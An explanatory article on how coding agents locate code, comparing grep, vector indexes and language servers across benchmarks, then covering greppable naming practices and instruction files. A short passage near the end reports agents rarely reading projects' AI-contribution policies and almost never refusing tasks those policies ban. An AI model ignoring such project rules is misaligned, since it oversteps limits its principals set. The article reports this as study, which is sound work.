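A search scores 1 for ranking the correct result first and 0.33 for ranking it seventh. For the query "simplify_regexp doesn't replace trailing groups", keyword search scored 1 and vector search scored 0.33. The query contains the function's name, so an exact match is enough. For "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero", which uses more common words, vector search scored 1 and keyword search scored 0.

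A vector index also returns only the nearest fragments, so it can't confirm that an agent has found every use of a name, whereas grep can if the name appears in the text.

### Cherny's account

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, explained the change in *Claude Code*, a May 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast. Very early versions used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. The setup was off-the-shelf, with embeddings from Voyage as far as he remembered, and it "worked pretty well". After trying several other tools, the team settled on letting the agent search repeatedly with ordinary commands, which Cherny said outperformed everything else "by a lot".

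He acknowledged that the comparison was informal: "There's some internal benchmarks also, but mostly vibes." Anthropic hasn't published the full data, so outsiders can't check how large the difference was or on which tasks it appeared.

Cherny's other reasons don't depend on those results. An index goes out of date as the code changes. It also has to be stored somewhere, and whoever stores it could be hacked. He also called text search "simpler" in a short public reply quoted in vadim-blog's *Agentic search*. He said on the podcast that text search takes more time and more tokens, and Anthropic sells those tokens as well as the agent.

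Companies that keep an index have partly addressed these objections. SuperAGI's agent, SuperCoder, detects which files have changed and re-indexes only the affected fragments. Cursor encrypts file paths and discards the code after indexing it, according to a June copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026). But Cursor's servers still hold numbers derived from a customer's code, and someone has to maintain these indexing systems.

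Cline, which also makes a coding agent, came to the same conclusion as Anthropic. In jxnl.co's *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents and You Should Too* (2025), a member of Cline's team argues that code is structured enough for an agent to explore directly. This is the company's judgement about its own product, not a measurement.

### Grep and vectors on 116 questions about chats

The widest comparison across harnesses doesn't involve code. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, used 116 questions about users' past conversations with an assistant. The researchers work at the consultancy PwC. They ran five models, each in their own harness, Chronos, and in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI. The agent could use either grep or vector search, and the results appeared either directly in the conversation or in a file that the agent had to open. These are four of the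 ten combinations, with the share of correct answers:

| Search method and delivery | Opus 4.6 in Chronos | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | GPT-5.4 in Chronos | GPT-5.4 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grep, direct | 93.1% | 76.7% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Vector, direct | 83.6% | 75.0% | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Grep, in a file | 80.2% | 68.1% | 87.1% | 55.2% |
| Vector, in a file | 81.9% | 79.3% | 75.0% | 67.2% |

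Grep scored higher than vector search in all ten combinations when the results appeared directly, though by only two questions in Claude Code with Opus. Vector search scored higher in five when the results went to a file. Switching harnesses changed Opus's grep score by 16 points, more than switching search methods did in either harness.

In Codex, grep's score fell by 38 points when the results went to a file. The search method was the same, so the agent probably had trouble opening and using the file. A team that tests search tools therefore also has to test how the results reach the model.

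The results varied between experiments. In a second experiment, also with the complete chat histories, Opus scored 94.0% with grep in Claude Code, up from 76.7% in the first. In Chronos, vector search beat grep this time, 92.2% to 89.7%. Chronos also put 15 vector results into the context before the agent's first search, even in the grep runs.

The questions suit grep because the answers are often exact dates or numbers from the conversation. Sen and colleagues warn that results could differ for code.

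### Finding a file and finishing the task

Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified* (2025) reports that adding embedding-based search didn't help the company's agent, which solved 65.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Grep and find, a command that looks up files by name, "were sufficient". In the same post, the company calls embedding-based search tools critical for the product it sells, an agent with an index.

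Colin Flaherty, who worked on the agent, explains in jxnl.co's *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)* that the agent was persistent. If one search failed, it tried another, so a better search tool mostly saved it some attempts. If one method finds the right file in 45% of searches and another in 60%, five independent attempts would raise those rates to 95% and 99%, shrinking the gap from 15 points to 4. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that has misunderstood the bug may keep looking in the wrong place.

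A test of a single search can therefore favour an index much more than a test of the finished work does. Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Isn't Memory*, measured both. They work at SuperAGI and tested its own SuperCoder with and without the index, keeping everything else the same. They also tested OpenCode, an open-source agent that uses text search. All three ran Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 programming tasks, three times each:

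| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right file among the first five the agent turned to | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Tasks solved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

The index improved search by 40 points but raised the share of solved tasks by only 8.5 points, though chance would not easily explain that gain. SuperCoder's lead over OpenCode is less certain. OpenCode, which never had an index, did slightly better than SuperCoder with its index removed, so removing an index from a harness designed around it may overstate what an index adds elsewhere.

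Heule, Jia and Jain, in *Improving agent with semantic search*, report Cursor's tests of its own product from November 2025. Agents with both vector search and grep answered questions about codebases 12.5% more accurately on average than agents with grep alone, with gains from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model. Cursor also compared users whose agent had vector search with users whose agent didn't. Users with vector search kept 0.3% more of the agent's code, and users without it sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that showed dissatisfaction. Cursor points out that many requests need no search, which dilutes the effect. The post doesn't give the number of questions or users.

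Cursor's index also differs from the one Anthropic dropped. Cursor trained its embedding model on agents' past sessions, using another model to estimate which code would have helped most at each step. Cherny's team rejected a general-purpose product, so the two companies' results don't contradict each other.

GitHub measured a smaller benefit. When it added vector search to its Copilot coding agent in March, tasks took 2% less time and quality didn't change (*Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search*, 2026).

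Rogut (2026), in *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code*, measured how many of the files an agent reads are relevant to its task. Rogut works for turbopuffer, which sells a vector database and whose customers include Cursor and Anthropic. On 50 tasks for which people had marked the relevant code, 65% of the files that standard Claude Code read were relevant. With vector search and a limit of 50 lines per read, this rose to 87%.

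Much of the improvement came from the limit. With the limit alone, about 80% of the files were relevant, so vector search accounted for about 7 of the 22 points. Standard Claude Code found the largest share of the relevant files because it read widely. Rogut didn't measure whether the agents completed the tasks.

*Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026), a later comparison by Augment, did measure completed tasks. Augment's indexed agent solved 51.80% of 731 tasks, compared with 50.21% for Cursor and 49.75% for Claude Code, all using Claude Opus 4.5. That is about 12 more tasks than Cursor and 15 more than Claude Code, although the post says 15 and 17. Differences this small could be chance, and the agents also differ in much more than search.

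One example from that test does show how text search can mislead agents. A password-handling bug in the program Ansible involved several layers of code. Grep easily found the top layer, and most agents stopped there, but the fix belonged in a low-level function.

### Repository size and the words in the question

When the agent had semantic search, Cursor's users kept 2.6% more of its code in codebases with at least 1,000 files, compared with 0.3% more overall. Flaherty expects embeddings to matter more in large codebases, and notes that the codebases in SWE-bench are fairly small. In a big repository, searching for a common word such as `retry` can return thousands of lines, and the agent is less likely to recognise the right one.

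Xue and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, found no such pattern. In one set of tasks, the advantage of vector search shrank, if anything, as repositories grew. But the repositories in their main test had at most 2,752 files, so the results are weak evidence about a company with hundreds of thousands.

The wording of the request had a clearer effect. One change to pandas, a data analysis library, was described in two ways. When the request said that `DataFrame.reset_index` "does not accept a tuple for the 'names' parameter", keyword search ranked the right file first and vector search ranked it seventh. The programmer's original title for the change also mentioned "DOC" and "docs", which drew keyword search towards documentation files. With that title, keyword search ranked the right file eighth and vector search ranked it first.

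Part of vector search's usual advantage comes from how researchers set up the comparison. Many split files into small fragments for both methods, which suits embedding models but handicaps keyword search. On cleaned-up bug reports, vector search led by 0.121 on the scale from 0 to 1. When keyword search ranked whole files, the lead shrank to 0.034.

Xue and colleagues then had a language model guess function names, file names and error terms that the code might contain, and added them to the keyword search. The model saw only the request. Vector search used the original request:

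| Requests | Vector search | Keyword search | Keyword search with guessed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up bug reports | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Descriptions of changes, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Descriptions of changes, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Descriptions of changes, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

This resembles what an agent does when it tries `dunning` after `retry` fails, and may be the best explanation of why grep works so well for agents. The guesses helped vector search much less. But these public repositories may have been in the model's training data, and names in a private codebase would probably be harder to guess, especially if the team uses words in unusual ways.

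The team also tested an agent with four search methods on 96 tasks. The share of runs in which it changed exactly the right files ranged from 13.5% to 17.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing the model had a much larger effect: on a subset of 30 tasks, the share ranged from 3% to 30%.

An earlier version of this test inflated the ordinary command line's score because the agent found the real fix in the repository's history in 8 of 30 runs. After the researchers removed this access, the score fell from 33.3% to 13.3%. The same problem can easily inflate the grep agent's score in comparisons that give only that agent a full command line.

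### Asking a language server

A third method uses the structure of the code. A language server is a program that analyses a codebase and can find where a function is defined and which lines call it. Code editors have long used language servers for their "go to definition" command. A simpler tool builds only a syntax tree, a record of each file's grammatical structure. This is enough to list functions and classes, but if two functions are named `refund`, the tool can't reliably identify which one a line calls.

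*Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared language servers with grep in three small studies, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. In the first, agents had to find the files to change for six bug reports. Agents with the language server used 6% more tokens than agents with grep to get the same result. Agents that had both tools never used the language server.

In the second study, the agents had to find every call to a function. On the Python library requests, every result from the language server agent was a real call, compared with 76% of the grep agent's results, which also included comments and unrelated functions with the same name. But both agents found only about two thirds of the real calls. The language server's benefit depended on the function's name. In a web framework called hono, it helped a lot with `parseAccept`, where only 7% of the grep agent's answers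 were correct, but added nothing for `decodeBase64`, where grep made no mistakes.

The result reversed on renames across several files. Grep completed all its runs on six renames, while the language server completed 67%. Showing the surrounding lines with each result raised the language server's rate to 83%. One of the remaining failures came from missing a comment that mentioned the old name. A language server doesn't count a comment as a use of the function, but a person doing the rename would want to change it. The server also returned one result instead of 14 until someone had opened the other files, and it didn't indicate that the list was incomplete.

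The samples are small, so the percentages are rough. A language server would also have missed the web shop's broken checkout, because it normally treats text such as `"orders_"` as ordinary data.

### Hybrids, and what agents use in late 2026

Since the methods fail on different questions, an obvious step is to combine them. One simple way is to add up scores based on each file's position in both lists:

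$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{vector}}} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}}$$

A file ranked fifth on both lists scores 0.031, higher than the 0.028 for a file ranked first on one list and thirtieth on the other. On 539 requests that Xue and colleagues set aside in advance, combining the lists this way scored 0.551, compared with 0.533 for vector search and 0.432 for keyword search.

They also tested about 30 automatic selectors and two language models, and none could reliably predict which method would work better for each request. According to Cursor's documentation, however, its agent chooses based on the type of request, using grep for a specific name and vector search followed by grep for a concept. Unlike a one-time selector, an agent can recover from a bad choice by trying the other tool.

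SuperCoder's index goes further and combines vectors, keywords and a map of which functions call each other. Another approach keeps text search but makes it faster. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) describes a subagent that Cognition trained to run many searches at once. Cognition, which sells the agents Devin and Windsurf, had found that these agents often spent over 60% of their first turn looking for context.

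The most recent descriptions of the leading agents show no common standard:

| Agent | How it finds code |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Text search by default, with language servers as optional plugins |
| Codex and Gemini CLI | Grep and other commands that the agent runs itself |
| Cursor | Text search and a vector index |
| GitHub Copilot coding agent | Text search and, since March 2026, vector search |
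| Augment's Auggie | An index of the whole codebase |
| Windsurf | A subagent trained for fast text search |
| Amazon's Kiro | Syntax trees for 18 languages, with optional language servers |

To use the optional tools in Claude Code, a programmer has to install a server and a plugin for each language, and the larger servers can use a lot of memory (Schmidt, 2026, *Stop Using Claude Code Like a Blind Typewriter*).

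Agents also don't always use the tools they have. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) tested agents that had both an index and a local copy of the code for Kubernetes, the container software. When a bug report named specific files, the agents skipped the index unless the tester ordered them to use it.

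## Code that text search can find

Agents rely heavily on grep, so a team can help them by writing code that a plain search will match. Advice on how to do this was first written for people. Moriz Büsing's essay *Greppability is an underrated code metric* (2024) is about maintaining unfamiliar code by hand and doesn't mention agents. When Büsing does this work, he spends much of his time searching for function names, class names and error messages. He writes that the worst case is when a search finds no uses of something and he wrongly concludes that it is no longer needed.

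### Büsing's three rules

**Don't assemble names from parts.** Suppose a database has two tables, `shipping_addresses` and `billing_addresses`. It is tempting to build the table name from the type of address:

```ts
const table = `${type}_addresses`
```

A search for `shipping_addresses` doesn't match this line. Büsing writes out both names in full instead, and applies the same rule to columns, object fields and functions.

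**Keep one name across the database, the server and the interface.** Databases often use names like `street_name`, while JavaScript programmers prefer `streetName`, so many programs convert one into the other:

```ts
return { streetName: row.street_name }  // two names to search for
return row                              // one name
```

**Prefer flat names to deep nesting.** A website in several languages keeps its texts in a translation file, and the code requests a text by its key, such as `t("checkout.address.title")`. Here are two ways to store it:

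```
{ "checkout": { "address": { "title": "Your address" } } }

{ "checkout.address.title": "Your address" }
```

Only the second version contains the full key. Similarly, `CheckoutAddressForm.tsx` is easier to find than `checkout/address/Form.tsx`, because a large program may have dozens of files named `Form.tsx`.

BiggerPockets' engineering rule *Write Greppable Code* also forbids assembled names, but for a different reason. The company's business teams know an event only as "Sign Up Created", so engineers need to be able to search for those exact words.

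### The seventh use of a table

The following case is constructed, with Büsing's table names. The web shop wants to say "delivery" instead of "shipping", and a programmer asks an agent to rename `shipping_addresses` to `delivery_addresses`. The agent runs grep and gets six lines:

```
db/schema.sql:12:CREATE TABLE shipping_addresses (
db/seed.sql:40:INSERT INTO shipping_addresses VALUES
api/checkout.ts:88:  db.from("shipping_addresses")
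api/labels.ts:23:  db.from("shipping_addresses")
jobs/cleanup.ts:17:  db.from("shipping_addresses")
reports/regions.sql:5:FROM shipping_addresses
```

The seventh use is in `api/account.ts`, which loads a customer's saved addresses:

```ts
function loadAddress(type: "shipping" | "billing", id: string) {
  return db.from(`${type}_addresses`).find(id)
}
```

The agent changes the six lines and renames the table in the database. All the tests pass, because the only test of the account page loads a billing address. After the release, every customer who opens a saved shipping address gets an error, because the code queries a table that no longer exists.

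A search for `_addresses` would have found the line, but as with the earlier rename of `orders_de`, nothing in the results showed that a use was missing. This version gives the agent all seven:

```ts
const ADDRESS_TABLES = {
  shipping: "shipping_addresses",
  billing: "billing_addresses",
}

function loadAddress(type: "shipping" | "billing", id: string) {
  return db.from(ADDRESS_TABLES[type]).find(id)
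}
```

The list also makes the rename smaller, because the agent has to change only one piece of text. In the old version, the table's name had to begin with the address type, so the agent would have had to rename the type throughout the program or rewrite the function.

### What programmers add for agents

A search can also fail by returning too much. *Naming Conventions*, a guide from the software project Agenter, tells contributors to avoid names such as `utils`, `helpers`, `common` and `manager` and to write `path_resolver` or `token_counter` instead. According to *Making Greppable Code*, specific names matter most for files, classes and methods, and less for variables inside a function, because the function already provides context.

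Even a specific name causes trouble if several things share it. *adit-code*, a tool that looks for code likely to make extra work for agents, counts such repeats as "grep noise". If five files each define a function named `_validate`, an agent searching for one of them also gets the other four. Opening those four files, at 2,000 tokens each, would add 8,000 tokens to the context. Xu's tests show the difference, as grep made no mistakes with `decodeBase64` but was nearly always wrong about `parseAccept`.

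Some languages make names more distinctive automatically. In *A Language For Agents*, Armin Ronacher (2026), who created the Python web framework Flask, praises Go because programmers normally have to write the package name before anything they import from it, as in `context.Context`. He also finds that agents struggle with aliases and barrel files. A barrel file only passes on names from other files, so an agent that follows an import to one still doesn't know where the code is.

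JavaScript's default exports cause a similar problem, because each file that imports one can give it a different name. A function defined as `refundOrder` may be `refund` in one file and `doRefund` in another. Under the heading "Grep-ability", Factory's *using linters to direct agents* therefore recommends an automatic check to encourage named exports.

It also helps if an agent can guess names and file locations. *A Codebase by an Agent for an Agent* (Culverhouse, 2025) describes building a framework with the coding agent Amp. Amp had named a function `present()`, and Culverhouse renamed it `swapScreens()`. Amp then kept searching for `present()` and had to try other words each time. So Culverhouse let Amp choose the names and file locations, and he reports that Amp works unusually well with the resulting code, though he isn't sure why.

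This advice can conflict with the advice to use distinctive names. "Present" is an ordinary word that also appears in comments and unrelated code, while `swapScreens` probably means only one thing. If the function is named `swapScreens`, a comment above it saying "presents the next frame" would let a search for either word find it.

Programmers also recommend smaller files but don't agree on how small. Dave Thomas, a co-author of *The Pragmatic Programmer*, had Claude design and run experiments on what kind of code suited it. In *Clean Code is Good For AIs, Too*, he reports a suggested limit of about 700 lines per module and functions of around four lines. He and Claude both graded the experiments, but he gives no figures for the results, so these suggestions are hard to assess. *adit-code* gives its best grade to files under 500 lines, but its automatic check allows up to 3,000 by default.

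Error messages need the same care as names, since they are often the only clue a programmer has. If a customer reports "Could not refund voucher" but the code contains `Could not ${action} ${item}`, a search for the message finds nothing. It is better to write out the fixed words and put anything variable at the end, as in `Could not refund voucher: ${code}`.

Finally, teams should delete code that nobody uses, because it still turns up in searches. An agent could find an abandoned refund function and fix it instead of the one customers use. But if a program assembles names at run time, code that appears unused may still be running. Büsing warned about this danger, so a team should write those names out in full before it lets an agent delete unused code.

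### Experiments that change the code and keep the task

The best evidence comes from giving agents the same task in two versions of the same program. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made clean and messy versions of six repositories, keeping each program's external behavior the same. For three repositories, agents created the messy version from clean code by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into larger ones. For the other three, agents created the clean version by cleaning up code that had become messy over time.

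Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version, 660 runs in all. The task descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find them. This table shows how the clean versions compared with the messy ones:

| Tasks | Hidden tests passed | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 | -0.9 points | -7.1% | -33.8% |
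| 14 that span several modules | -2.6 points | -10.7% | -50.8% |
| 13 in one very complex function or class | +0.1 points | +1.8% | -20.2% |

The agent passed about 92% of the tests in both versions, so clean code saved some work but didn't make the agent more successful. The saving is uncertain for any one task, since the agent used more tokens in the clean version on 11 of the 27 tasks in the last two rows. On the remaining six tasks, which were in parts of the code that were the same in both versions, input tokens still differed by 3.8%.

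Two examples suggest that splitting up a function helps if the agent can use the new names to find the right code, and otherwise gives it more to read. In BCEL, a Java library, the clean-up had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call about ten named helpers each. The agent could grep for the right helper and used 35% fewer input tokens, even though the files were no smaller. In another program, Genie, the clean-up had added helpers around a piece of complicated logic but left the logic as it was, and the agent used 8% more tokens.

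Cleaning changed many things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the saving came from searchable names. Both researchers work at SonarSource, which sells the program they used to measure cleanliness.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested names by themselves. They consistently renamed a repository's own files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere the agent looked. The new names were plausible and just as easy to search for. Agents still did worse on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

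| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with new names | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | +162% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | +108% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | +218% |

These are well-known open-source projects, and the models had probably seen their names in training. To check this, Chen and colleagues took 110 tasks dating from after GPT-5.4-mini's release and changed the names, the order of the code and some of its wording, all at once. The model solved 17.27% of the tasks both with and without the changes, but the changes made it use 22% more input tokens. Familiarity therefore probably explains much of the loss. But 17.27% is only about 19 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

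The results fit Culverhouse's experience with `present()`, since in both cases the agent searched more when the code didn't use the name it expected. A team can't use them to estimate how much it would gain from more distinctive names in its own private code, because the old names weren't in the model's training data either.

A misleading name can do more harm than a meaningless one. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that models did worse on coding tasks when names were replaced with anonymous ones, and worst when the new names suggested the wrong meaning. The effects were smaller and less consistent when a model could work out the answer without the name. A team should therefore rename a function when its job changes. If `refundOrder` now only creates a request that needs approval, a search will still find it, but an agent may treat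 it as if it pays the customer.

Agents also have to understand the code they find. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) generated artificial programs and added up to 200 functions that the agent didn't need to change. Agents remained nearly perfect because they could use grep to find the right functions, while models without tools became less accurate. They then asked agents to merge two similar classes by moving the shared logic into a third and keeping every difference. Accuracy dropped sharply as the classes grew. Agents relied too much on names and had trouble with single-line differences.

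With good names, an agent working on the web shop would find both the German and the French refund functions, but it might still miss the one line in which they differ. Greppable code lets agents find things with less searching, which fits Trivedi and Schmitt's result that agents used fewer tokens without passing more tests.

### Comparisons across files and projects

Most other evidence compares different files or projects, so something other than the names or structure may explain the results. The data behind *adit-code* cover 1,840 files in 49 repositories. The tool's developer compared properties of each file with the number of tool calls that agents spent on it in recorded SWE-bench runs:

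| Property of the file | Median correlation with tool calls | Repositories with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | 0.474 | 49 of 49 |
| Deepest nesting | 0.344 | 48 of 49 |
| Most parameters in one function | 0.311 | 46 of 49 |
| Grep noise | 0.241 | 38 of 49 |
| Number of files that import it | 0.165 | 40 of 49 |
| Imports used by no other file | 0.135 | 39 of 49 |

File length was the best predictor, as total program length was in the SlopCodeBench data. This is partly mechanical, because agents read long files in several pieces. Long files also define more names, so they are more likely to share one with another file. The published figures don't separate grep noise from length, so the correlation of 0.241 is weak support for renaming `_validate`. The last property had the weakest relation to the agents' work. It concerns constants and functions that *adit-code*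 would move into the only file that uses them.

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) used 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories to train a program to predict whether an agent would ever solve a task. Given one task that the agent had solved at least once and one that it never had, the program ranked them correctly 86% of the time. The best predictors were how many lines the correct fix deletes, how many separate places it changes and how far apart those places are. The size and layout of the repository also mattered, and the program's inputs included the number of file names that occur more than once.

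The program still ranked 84% of the pairs correctly using only the repository's properties. But Al-Haque and Johnson assigned individual tasks at random to training and testing, so both sets probably included tasks from the same repositories. The program may partly have learned to recognize the hard repositories rather than what made them hard.

CodeScene, a code analysis company, gives each file a CodeHealth score from 1 to 10 based on problems such as deep nesting and overly complex functions. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) had models refactor 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests, then ran the original tests on the results. All five medium-sized models broke programs that scored at least 9 less often than the others, by about 15% to 31%. The best of these models, Qwen3-Coder, broke 19% of the higher-scoring programs and 28%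 of the rest.

For stronger tools, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% of the healthy programs and 16% of the others. Claude Code broke about 4% and 5%, partly because it often changed little more than names and formatting. The researchers tested these two on only 1,000 programs, so they could have missed a small effect. Two of the four researchers work at CodeScene.

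A follow-up study, *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026), had an agent try to improve such code by refactoring 24,620 contest programs twice, once with CodeScene's reports and once without. With the reports, the share of programs that passed their tests and also got a better score was 21 to 26 percentage points higher, but the agent used three to five times as many tokens. The agent was trying to raise the same score that the researchers used to judge it. On the least healthy code, the reports did more harm than good because the agent attempted bigger changes and broke more programs. The model was fairly small, so a stronger agent might do better.

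### Repetition, naming styles and generated names

Writing names out in full means repeating them. The web shop's list of address tables has two entries, but a list of order tables for 30 countries would have 30, and someone would have to add a line for each new country. *Agent-Readable Code*, a set of instructions for agents, argues that the advice not to repeat yourself partly reverses when the reader finds code by searching.

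That goes too far if it means copying logic. The list repeats only names, and the code that loads an address is still written only once. If a team wrote a separate loading function for each country, an agent would have to find and change 30 near-copies, and could easily confuse them.

Keeping one name everywhere has other drawbacks. TypeScript code full of names like `street_name` looks wrong to many programmers, and *Making Greppable Code* advises following each language's usual style. Passing a database row straight to the interface, as Büsing does, can also expose columns that the customer shouldn't see.

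The gain is small if the program converts names mechanically, because one search finds both forms:

```
grep -riE "street_?name" .
```

Here `-i` ignores case and the question mark makes the underscore optional. This wouldn't help if the database uses `zip_code` and the interface uses `postalCode`. A team could therefore let each language keep its own naming style but require the same words across all of them.

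Frameworks often generate names that appear nowhere in a team's code. If an order has a `status` field with a fixed list of choices, Django creates a method named `get_status_display()`. A search for its definition fails because Django's source contains only the pattern `get_%s_display`. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent knew Django well enough to search for the pattern and produced a fix in 37 actions. After the researchers changed the names, it needed 217 actions to produce the same fix.

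Popular frameworks are less of a problem than ones a team has written itself, whose patterns are not in any model's training data. Giving up a framework to make its names searchable would rarely be worth it. Listing the generated names in a comment takes less work, as long as someone keeps the list up to date.

Library authors have a good reason to use the re-exports that Ronacher dislikes. *For Python packages, file structure != API* explains that re-exports let them move code between files without breaking other people's programs. In its example, users still write the library's name first, as in `tekst.Token`, so a search for uses works well even though the definition is one step further away.

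### Better search tools and types

A more basic objection is that teams shouldn't adapt their code to a crude search tool. *The Agentic Inner Loop* argues that text search loads irrelevant code and gets overloaded names wrong, while a semantic index can return the answer in one call. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) offers some support. Agents that could query a map of the repository's structure while locating a fault cost 26% less to run and solved about the same share of tasks (55.4%). In one example, two queries replaced searches and file reads that had used about 25,000 tokens.

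But such tools help only if agents use them. In a 20-task pilot for *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), agents could use a tool that showed which functions call each other, but they mostly used grep. An agent designed around a graph of these calls scored 23.7 percentage points lower than one that started with grep. The researchers therefore wrote the call information into the code as short comments that grep can find.

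Xu suggests that agents prefer grep because their training data contain many examples of people using it and hardly any of programs querying a language server. If so, training could change the preference. Grep also has a more lasting advantage, according to Ronacher. It works on a single downloaded file or an incomplete example, where no language server is running.

Types, which tell a compiler what kind of value each part of a program may hold, are a stronger alternative for some renames. TypeScript can work out that `${type}_addresses` must be either `shipping_addresses` or `billing_addresses`. If the shop's database library also had an up-to-date list of tables, the compiler would reject the account page as soon as the agent renamed one, even without a test. The compiler would not check the sales report in `reports/regions.sql`, so the agent would still need grep there.

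## Instruction files and team rules: what tests show

Most team rules reach an agent only as text, so they work only if the agent reads the text and acts on it. A compiler, by contrast, rejects a wrong table name whether or not the agent knows the team's naming rule. Suppose the web shop adopts Büsing's rule that programmers write every table name out in full. The team can put this rule in the instruction file, load it only when an agent needs it, or write a program that rejects code that breaks the rule.

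### How a rule reaches the agent

The harness loads the instruction file in every session, so every rule in it is in the context even when the agent is only fixing a typo in an email template.

Some harnesses can also load rules on demand. In Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a team can keep a rule in its own file with a list of paths. The harness then loads the rule when the agent reads or changes a matching file:

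```
---
paths:
  - "api/**/*.ts"
---
Write every table name out in full.
```

A simpler version is a pointer in the instruction file to another document, which the agent has to decide to open.

An automatic check can be a linter or a test. A hook, a program that runs at a fixed moment such as before each commit, can start the check on the programmer's computer. An agent or programmer can skip a commit hook with a single option, so teams often rerun important checks on a server for every proposed change.

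| Where the rule is | Context it uses | What happens if the agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The text of the rule, in every session | Nothing, unless a reviewer notices |
| File that loads on demand | The text of the rule, in sessions that touch matching files | Nothing, unless a reviewer notices |
| Automatic check | Nothing until code breaks the rule, then an error message | The check fails, and the agent has to change the code |

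Loading on demand can also fail without an error message. Claude Code ignores unknown settings, so if someone types `path` instead of `paths`, the rule loads in every session. If an on-demand file has more than 40,000 characters, an agent with a 200,000-token context window gets only the beginning and a note to read the rest.

Pointers depend even more on the agent. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects that have policies about contributions made with AI. The agents opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs. Reminders and quotations from the policy helped with some rules. They raised the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its use of AI from 37% to as much as 77%. But even when shown the exact wording of a ban on AI contributions, three of the four agents never refused the task, and GPT-5.5 refused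 in at most 10% of runs. If the web shop wants to keep agents out of its customer database, it should withhold the password instead of writing a rule.

### Success rates, time and tokens

Two tests of instruction files from early 2026 seem to have conflicting results. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents complete more tasks with such a file. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file, and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench, whose projects had none. Four agents attempted each task once without a file and once with a model-generated file. They also attempted the 138 new tasks once with the developers' own file. Hidden tests checked whether each solution worked.

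Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and by 2 points on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could be chance. The average cost per task rose for every agent, as these figures for the 138 new tasks show:

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
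| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

The length of the instruction files explains little of the increase in cost. The developers' files averaged 641 words, or roughly 850 tokens. Claude Code took about 45 steps per task, so it processed some 38,000 extra tokens, which would cost about a cent if read from the cache, but its cost per task rose by 15 cents. Most of the increase must therefore come from extra work, and the agents did run more tests and search and read more files when they had an instruction file. They also followed much of the files' instructions. For example, they used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't.

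Descriptions of the repository's layout were less useful. Eight of the 12 developer-written files contained one. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps each agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed, and instruction files did not meaningfully reduce that number. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an instruction file, partly because it searched for the file even though it was already in its context.

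*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the file affects an agent's efficiency. Codex redid 124 small changes from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. The file cut the median time from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%) and median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens (16.6%). Median input rose by 3.4%, however, and input made up about 98% of all tokens. The researchers checked 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made real changes, but they didn't test whether those changes worked.

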